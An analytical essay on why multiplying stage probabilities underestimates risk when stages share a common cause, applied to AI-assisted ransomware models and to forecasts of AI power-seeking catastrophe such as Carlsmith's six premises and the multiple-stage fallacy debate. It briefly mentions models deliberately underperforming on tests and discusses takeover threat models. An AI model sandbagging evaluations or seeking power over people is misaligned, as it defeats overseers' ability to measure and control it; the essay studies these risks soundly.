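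SaferAI explains these values by what the attacker already controls. Its estimate for moving between machines assumes that the attacker has gained higher privileges, and its estimate for collecting data assumes administrator access. In explaining these two estimates, SaferAI doesn't mention that an attacker who has got this far is probably better than average. The values are therefore conditional on the attacker's position in the network, but apparently not on what reaching it reveals about the attacker's skill.

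This matters less when the scenario narrows the range of attackers. Anterola and colleagues don't condition phase probabilities on their five attacker tiers, which run from low-skill criminals to nation states. But the ransomware values come from a scenario with one type of attacker, so differences between tiers don't affect that chain, though differences within the tier and between targets still do.

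### Treating capability as a step of its own

A shorter formula puts capability first. As Murray and colleagues report it, Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

This formula includes capability once, as a yes-or-no question, instead of averaging it into every step. If the second and third probabilities are each conditional on the steps before them, the product is exact. A five-step chain whose steps each include a 10% chance that the system is capable at all counts that 10% five times.

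Some error can remain, because "exists" covers a range of capability. Suppose a dangerous capability exists with probability 0.1, and that in a fifth of those cases it is extreme. If the capability is moderate, misuse has probability 0.2 and harm given misuse has probability 0.1. If it is extreme, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.7. The true probability of the scenario is then 0.010. An assessor who averages the chance of harm over all cases where the capability exists, rather than only those where someone misuses it, gets 0.0062. The true probability is 1.6 times as large (R = 1.6). Wisakanto and colleagues sort likelihoods into bands that span orders of magnitude, so an error of this size would rarely move a scenario by more than one band.

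A *Bayesian network* can represent capability in more detail. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a probability table that depends on the variables that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable, with phishing as a case study. The networks would combine benchmark results, red-teaming (experts trying to make a system misbehave) and other evidence, represent uncertainty explicitly, and update the estimates as new evidence arrives.

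A Bayesian network avoids the error only if it has a capability variable with an arrow to every step that depends on it. The software then averages over capability after multiplying the step probabilities. If the modeller leaves those arrows out, the software multiplies step probabilities that have already been averaged over capability. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, but they lose the uncertainty about real capability at a given score because no variable represents it. A simulation of an AI incident from September 2026 has arrows from capability to four of its five stages.

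The workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* noted that many analyses of catastrophic AI risk have no probability model. The scenarios they use instead can be a good starting point for building one, since an analyst who describes a low-capability and a high-capability scenario has already separated the capability levels. The analyst still has to estimate how likely each scenario is.

### The objection that testing reveals capability

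If a model's capability were known exactly and no other factor affected more than one step, multiplying its step probabilities would be correct and R would be 1, because the probabilities would already be conditional on that capability. A developer might argue on this basis that the problem doesn't arise for a model it has already tested.

But a benchmark score leaves a lot of uncertainty. SaferAI's ransomware scenario fixes the benchmark level, yet the 90% range is 0.10 to 0.92 for running malicious code and 0.18 to 0.95 for gaining higher privileges. Some of this uncertainty reflects disagreement about individual steps, which does not raise R, but some probably reflects doubt about what the score means for real attacks.

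This could have at most a modest effect on the scenario. Suppose one unknown quantity caused all the uncertainty in the nine steps, so that their low values occur together and so do their high values. The low, most likely and high values multiply to 0.0003, 0.11 and 0.51, which average 0.17 with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine average step probabilities gives 0.077, so R is about 2.2. That is small next to the uncertainty about how many groups would attack, so the developer's objection has some practical force for scenarios like this one, where each step is more likely than not.

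This argument is much weaker for attacks whose steps are hard. When the average probability of a step is 0.1 and the remaining uncertainty is only half a logit, multiplying the averages for five steps gives a probability 5.7 times too low.

A score can also systematically understate a model's capability, because testers may not get the model's best performance or the model may deliberately underperform (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that representing this possibility would introduce a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk across all their models, with more influence than any other parameter.

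Suppose the test results imply that a model completes each of five steps 30% of the time, but there is a 10% chance that the testers missed its real ability, in which case it completes each step 80% of the time. Ignoring that chance gives a 0.0024 probability of completing all five steps. Multiplying the average step probabilities, 0.35 each, gives 0.0053. The correct probability is 0.035, about 14 times the first estimate and 6.7 times the second.

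Benchmarks also stop being informative as models improve. Anterola and colleagues exclude Cybench from their indicators because the best score has reached about 93%. A model that can do nearly every task may be slightly or far more capable than the benchmark requires. SaferAI's "saturated" setting is therefore a lower limit on capability, and experts estimating for it have to imagine how far above that limit the system might be. Models don't solve tasks in a strict order of difficulty either, although the question to the experts assumes they do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists this assumption as a limitation, because two models with the same score may have solved different tasks.

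### How to repair a multiplied chain

An assessor can correct the error without a copula or a large network:

1. List a few capability levels, described by what the system can do in practice rather than by its score.
2. Give each level a probability, using test results, trends and the chance that the tests missed something.
3. Ask experts for the probability of each step at each level, assuming that the earlier steps succeeded.
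4. Multiply the step probabilities within each level.
5. Average the results, weighting each level by its probability.

SaferAI asked how AI changes the probability of each of five technical steps, and the example below uses those steps. The figures are illustrative and describe a better-defended company than the one in SaferAI's scenario. A system at the low level is less useful in real attacks than its score suggests, one at the middle level performs as expected, and one at the high level can carry out most attacks alone.

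| | Low | Middle | High | Average over levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of this level | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Initial access | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Running malicious code | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gaining higher privileges | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Moving between machines | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Encrypting files and disabling backups | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
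| All five steps | 0.000045 | 0.0086 | 0.41 | 0.044 |

The attack succeeds with probability 0.044. Multiplying the five averages in the last column gives 0.0019, so R is about 24.

About 94% of the 0.044 comes from the high level. If the assessor halves that level's probability to 0.05 and moves the difference to the low level, the answer falls to 0.023. Doubling every step probability at the low level barely changes the answer. The experts should therefore spend most of their time on how likely the high level is and what a system at that level could do.

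Each level needs to be narrow enough that capability doesn't vary much within it. If the assessor merges the middle and high levels into one with probability 0.4 and multiplies the average step probabilities within it, the answer falls from 0.044 to 0.013, because the merged level contains the same error on a smaller scale. The assessor can check for this by splitting the most important level in two. If half of the high-level systems are somewhat weaker than the table assumes and half somewhat stronger, so that 0.8 becomes 0.7 or 0.9 and 0.9 becomes 0.85 or 0.95, the answer rises only to 0.048. Three levels are therefore enough here.

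A factor that affects the whole attack should be counted only once. For example, an attacker may have to get past the safeguards that stop an AI model from helping with crime. If the chance of success is 0.5 and one success gives access for the entire attack, the chain's probability should be halved. An expert who instead halves each of the five step estimates divides it by 32. SaferAI suggests adding access as a single factor, and Anterola and colleagues multiply the total harm by one number that depends on how the developer releases the model.

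The repair assumes that the steps are independent within each capability level, or that experts' estimates for each step fully account for the earlier successes. If targets' defences differ greatly, the assessor can divide targets into kinds, just as capability is divided into levels. Three capability levels and two kinds of target would make six combinations, each with its own product and weight.

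### What the repair costs in expert time

An expert who gives one marginal probability per step makes five estimates for this chain. Estimating each step at each of the three capability levels takes 15, plus two for the probabilities of the levels, since the third follows from the other two. For SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert makes 50 estimates in each of two rounds, covering five benchmark tasks for each of ten factors. Each estimate includes a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. Murray and colleagues say the whole process takes up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. If the time is proportional to the number of estimates, 17 per round would take up to about ten days.

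SaferAI has already done most of the work needed to include uncertainty about how a system would score, because its experts gave probabilities at five levels of benchmark performance. It now needs only a probability for each level and a link between the two benchmarks.

To account for uncertainty about real capability at a given score, experts could give every estimate at three levels of real capability for each score, but this would triple the number of estimates from 50 to 150 per round. It would need fewer estimates to define five levels of real capability and ask for the 50 estimates at those levels instead. The experts would then say how likely each level is for a system with a given score. That takes 4 numbers for each of the five scores, or 20 in total, which makes 70 per round. Murray and colleagues plan something similar for future work, a single abstract measure of capability that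 combines evidence from several benchmarks.

If 17 estimates are too many, two may be enough for an approximate answer. The assessor can estimate the probability that the system is at the high level and the probability that a system at that level would complete the whole attack. In the example, these are 0.1 and 0.41, and their product is 0.041, compared with 0.044 from the full table.

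## Expert forecasts: the dispute over multiplying stages of an AI catastrophe

SaferAI's experts estimated probabilities for the steps of attacks that criminals already carry out. Forecasters have also multiplied stage probabilities for an unprecedented harm, the permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Critics call the error in such estimates the *multiple-stage fallacy*, but the term covers several different mistakes, only some of which arise because the stages depend on the same AI capability.

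### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates the probability that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

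| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
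| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six premises. His low and high guesses for the premises give results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10% without giving new values for the premises.

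Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises, so by the chain rule the product is exact if the numbers reflect that conditioning. Some clearly do, since Carlsmith writes that the probability of premise 4 goes up a lot once he assumes premises 2 and 3. But he also warns that such updates may be hard to imagine, in which case he would have treated the premises as less correlated than they are.

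At least two shared factors connect the premises. One is capability. More capable systems are more useful, which strengthens the incentives to build them, but they can also do more damage and are harder to stop. The other is how well governments and companies respond to warnings. Carlsmith doubts premise 4 partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. If premise 4 comes true anyway, that response was inadequate, which is evidence that the response at premise 5 will be too.

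Even if he had made no such updates, the chain could be no more likely than its least likely premise, so the correct figure could be at most 40%, or 7.8 times his estimate. If he had updated, but not enough, the error would be smaller.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The name "multiple stage fallacy" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely. The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* describes his main example in detail. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these gives about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

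According to Arbital, a low initial probability may have been reasonable, and the more likely mistake was assigning 50% to the later stages without assuming that Trump had already won the earlier ones. Trump's unknown strength as a candidate is analogous to AI capability. Suppose Silver had thought that Trump's chance at each stage was the same unknown number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each stage would have an average probability of 50%, but the chance of passing all six would be 1 in 7, or 14%, about nine times the product of the six averages. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two would be 5 in 7, or 71%.

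That is close to the market's 75%, though partly by luck, since traders also had polls and delegate counts. This is a single case, and critics chose it because the forecast failed.

Yudkowsky concludes that people should give up the method altogether. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, disagrees. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) works. Kaufman points out that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier stages going right. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived person's brain would be too expensive, because a society able to scan the brain would probably also have very cheap computers. He agrees that nobody can fully adjust their estimates for surprising events that haven't happened, and sees this as a reason to treat such predictions as tentative.

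He also argues that the method works well in business, where companies estimate what share of people will pass through each stage towards a purchase. It does, but this doesn't carry over to forecasts. A company measures the rate at each stage among the people who reached it, so its rates are already conditional on the earlier stages. A forecaster has to do that conditioning in their head.

### The parts that shared capability doesn't explain

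Arbital says that, besides updating too little, people avoid extreme probabilities, overlook alternative routes and, if sceptical, list more stages than necessary.

Forecasters who avoid extreme probabilities would make errors even if everyone knew exactly how capable the AI system was. Suppose a chain has six stages, each with a correct conditional probability of 95%, and a cautious forecaster says 85% for each. The product is 38% instead of 74%. On unlikely steps, the same habit makes the estimate too high. A forecaster who says 15% where the correct figure is 5% triples the estimate at each such step. For the ransom attack and similar chains, whose steps are each unlikely, this bias would offset some of the error from shared capability.

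Leaving out alternative routes is an error in the tree's structure that always makes the estimate too low, but by less if the routes depend on the same capability. The size of the omission depends on the question. Carlsmith mentions systems that developers deploy by accident and systems that seek power without meeting his definition of APS, but the percentage point or two he allows for them is small next to his other uncertainties.

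Listing extra stages lowers the estimate if the probabilities are marginal rather than conditional, as when an assessor splits the steps of the ransom attack, or if the forecaster is reluctant to give any stage more than 90%. As a check, Carlsmith reformulated his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. He doesn't think this does much to rule out bias, since he was used to the six-premise version and tried to keep the numbers consistent. He also points out that using very few premises can hide how many things must happen for a catastrophe to occur.

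### The correlations between reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, looks for evidence of correlation in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, in which reviewers gave their own probabilities for his six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, the post calculates whether reviewers who gave a high probability to one also tended to give a high probability to the other. The correlation is positive for 13 pairs. If each correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

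*Multiple stages of fallacy* gives this test almost no weight, partly because the 15 correlations all come from the same six sets of answers and so are not independent. If premise 1 correlates positively with both premise 2 and premise 3, premises 2 and 3 will tend to correlate positively too. With only two reviewers, at least 13 pairs would be positive whenever one reviewer gave higher answers on all six premises, which happens by chance 3% of the time. For ten reviewers with unrelated, normally distributed answers, the probability of at least 13 positive pairs is about 1%. Allowing for the dependence therefore weakens the result but doesn't remove it.

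A single unusual reviewer is a bigger problem. Soares answered the three-premise version with 85%, 95% and 95% in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. To include him, the post spreads each 95% over the premises it replaced, which gives about 97% each for two premises and 98% each for three, much higher than Carlsmith's own figures. Suppose one of ten reviewers is two standard deviations above the others on every premise and the other nine give unrelated answers. Each pair of premises then has roughly a 90% chance of a positive correlation, so we would expect 13 or 14 of the 15 pairs to be positive.

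A second set of forecasts points the same way. In May 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment reported estimates from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Their pooled probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%. Their pooled probability that all six premises are true was 1%, about five times as high. Forecasters who gave every premise a high probability could produce this gap, because their products would pull up the average. But the way the company pooled the answers could also produce it, and because the 1% is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 7.

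### What correlated forecasters say about correlated events

Even a strong correlation across forecasters' answers would not show that the events are correlated, and the events can be correlated without it. Ten forecasters might all share the beliefs about capability held by the assessor in the ransom attack, and all give 0.098 for each step. Their answers would not vary, so they would show no correlation, although each forecaster believes the steps are strongly dependent.

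Each forecaster might instead condition correctly on the earlier premises, making every individual product exact, while some are still more pessimistic than others at every stage. *Multiple stages of fallacy* suggests how this could arise. Someone who believes that commercial incentives usually overwhelm caution will give high probabilities both to companies building APS systems and to companies deploying them recklessly. Someone who expects sudden jumps in capability will expect both alignment (making the systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and recovery from failure to be harder.

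The correlation matters when an assessor doesn't know which forecaster to trust. The pessimist's view and the optimist's view are then two possible states of the world, much like high and low capability. If the first three premises come true, the assessor should trust the pessimist more and raise the probabilities of the remaining ones. According to *Multiple stages of fallacy*, people update too little mainly because they can see that someone else's view has predicted events better without understanding that view well enough to apply it to the next stage.

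Some of the correlation may come from people's temperament rather than from the world. An assessor who thinks so might want to remove that part, but mixing different people's answers removes all of the correlation, including the part that reflects the world.

### "Dissolving" AI risk

Bates mixes answers in this way in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*. He wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone builds human-level AI. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes human-level AI is invented. Their average answers multiply to 18.7%, while their average direct estimate of the probability of catastrophe was 23.2%.

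Bates then applied a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the number of alien civilisations. A computer built each synthetic forecast by picking one respondent's answer for the first stage, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplying the six answers. After 5,000 repetitions, the geometric mean of the results was 1.6%, which is the essay's headline figure. About half of the synthetic forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

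He explains that one low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers elsewhere can't compensate because no probability exceeds 1. This is correct, but how many products contain a low answer depends on whether the same people give all the low answers.

In this illustration, a tenth of respondents give each of the six stages a 5% probability, and the rest give each stage 80%. The second column takes each stage's probability from a random respondent, and the third keeps each respondent's answers together.

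| | Draw each stage separately | Keep each respondent's answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of catastrophe | 15% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 5% | 5% |
| Share of forecasts below 3% | 47% | 10% |

Drawing each stage's answer separately spreads the low answers across more forecasts, so nearly half of the synthetic forecasts contain at least one low answer, although only a tenth of the respondents think the risk is below 3%. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the average by a factor of 1.6 and reduces the share of low-risk forecasts by a factor of almost five. The geometric mean is the same either way, because its logarithm is the sum of the average log probabilities for each stage, which doesn't depend on how the answers are combined. A headline figure based on the geometric mean therefore can't show whether correlation matters.

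Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". Readers of the essay argued that people who disagree about every stage probably do so because of some underlying difference in how they see the world. In reply, he tested the survey for correlations and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the stage about how hard alignment is. He argued that merging stages that are hard to tell apart had not changed his conclusion.

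One reader proposed multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with the synthetic forecasts. The synthetic forecasts averaged about 9.6%, while the respondents' own products averaged about 17.3%, higher by a factor of 1.8. He judged that an error of this size was neither obviously negligible nor fatal when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. The factor of 1.8 is the best available measurement of how correlation between forecasters affects an estimate of AI catastrophe. It is small because the respondents gave most stages high probabilities, which limits the error.

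Two details make the correlation explanation less certain. First, the geometric mean also rose, from 1.6% to 2.3%, which correlation alone can't cause. Some respondents skipped questions, so the two calculations probably use slightly different sets of answers. Second, independent draws gave 9.6%, about half of the 18.7% from the survey's average answers, but they should on average match the product of ordinary averages. The published averages may have been calculated from odds, which would make them higher for likely stages.

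Apart from correlation, an assessor has to decide whether the geometric mean is the right summary. The geometric mean is closer to the risk in a typical forecast, but a decision based on expected harm needs the ordinary average. Bates notes that the few high-risk worlds must be very dangerous to balance the many low-risk ones. His advice to spend more on finding out which kind of world we are in doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

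### A network of premises

Another forecaster replaced the chain with a Bayesian network in which the design of an AI system affects both whether someone builds it and whether it can escape human control. To reflect uncertainty about the inputs, the forecaster drew the network's probabilities from distributions 10,000 times for each year. The estimated chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI was 1.7% by 2070, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and 6.5% by 2100.

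Two of the network's starting propositions are that human-level AI is affordable to build and that a workable design exists. Each has a probability of 65% by 2070. The network has no arrow between them and no common cause, so it treats them as independent and gives a 42% chance that both are true. If the overall pace of AI progress determines both, that chance could be as high as 65%. Repeated sampling doesn't correct for this, because the simulation draws each input separately.

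### How much of the disagreement multiplication can explain

Soares puts the probability of catastrophe at 77%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. He suspects his figure is slightly too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. It can't be much too low for that reason, because correcting for correlation could raise it to at most 85%, the probability of his least likely premise.

Correlation cannot explain the gap between Carlsmith and Soares either. Even if all of Carlsmith's conditional probabilities were marginal ones, the overall probability would be at most 40% in the six-premise version and 20% in the three-premise version. Most of the disagreement is about individual premises. Carlsmith gives a 20% chance that deployed systems with dangerous goals would disempower humanity, and Soares gives 95%. Soares also thinks capability may rise abruptly once systems can reason deeply enough,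 for instance to design working nanotechnology, whereas Carlsmith expects that partial success would already be useful and that progress could be more gradual.

Others think Carlsmith's figures are too high. Many arguments for AI risk rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea do not establish what the argument needs. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 deserve much lower probabilities. Lower probabilities would also increase the largest possible error from multiplying, so a forecaster who agrees with him has more reason to check that each figure assumes the earlier premises came true.
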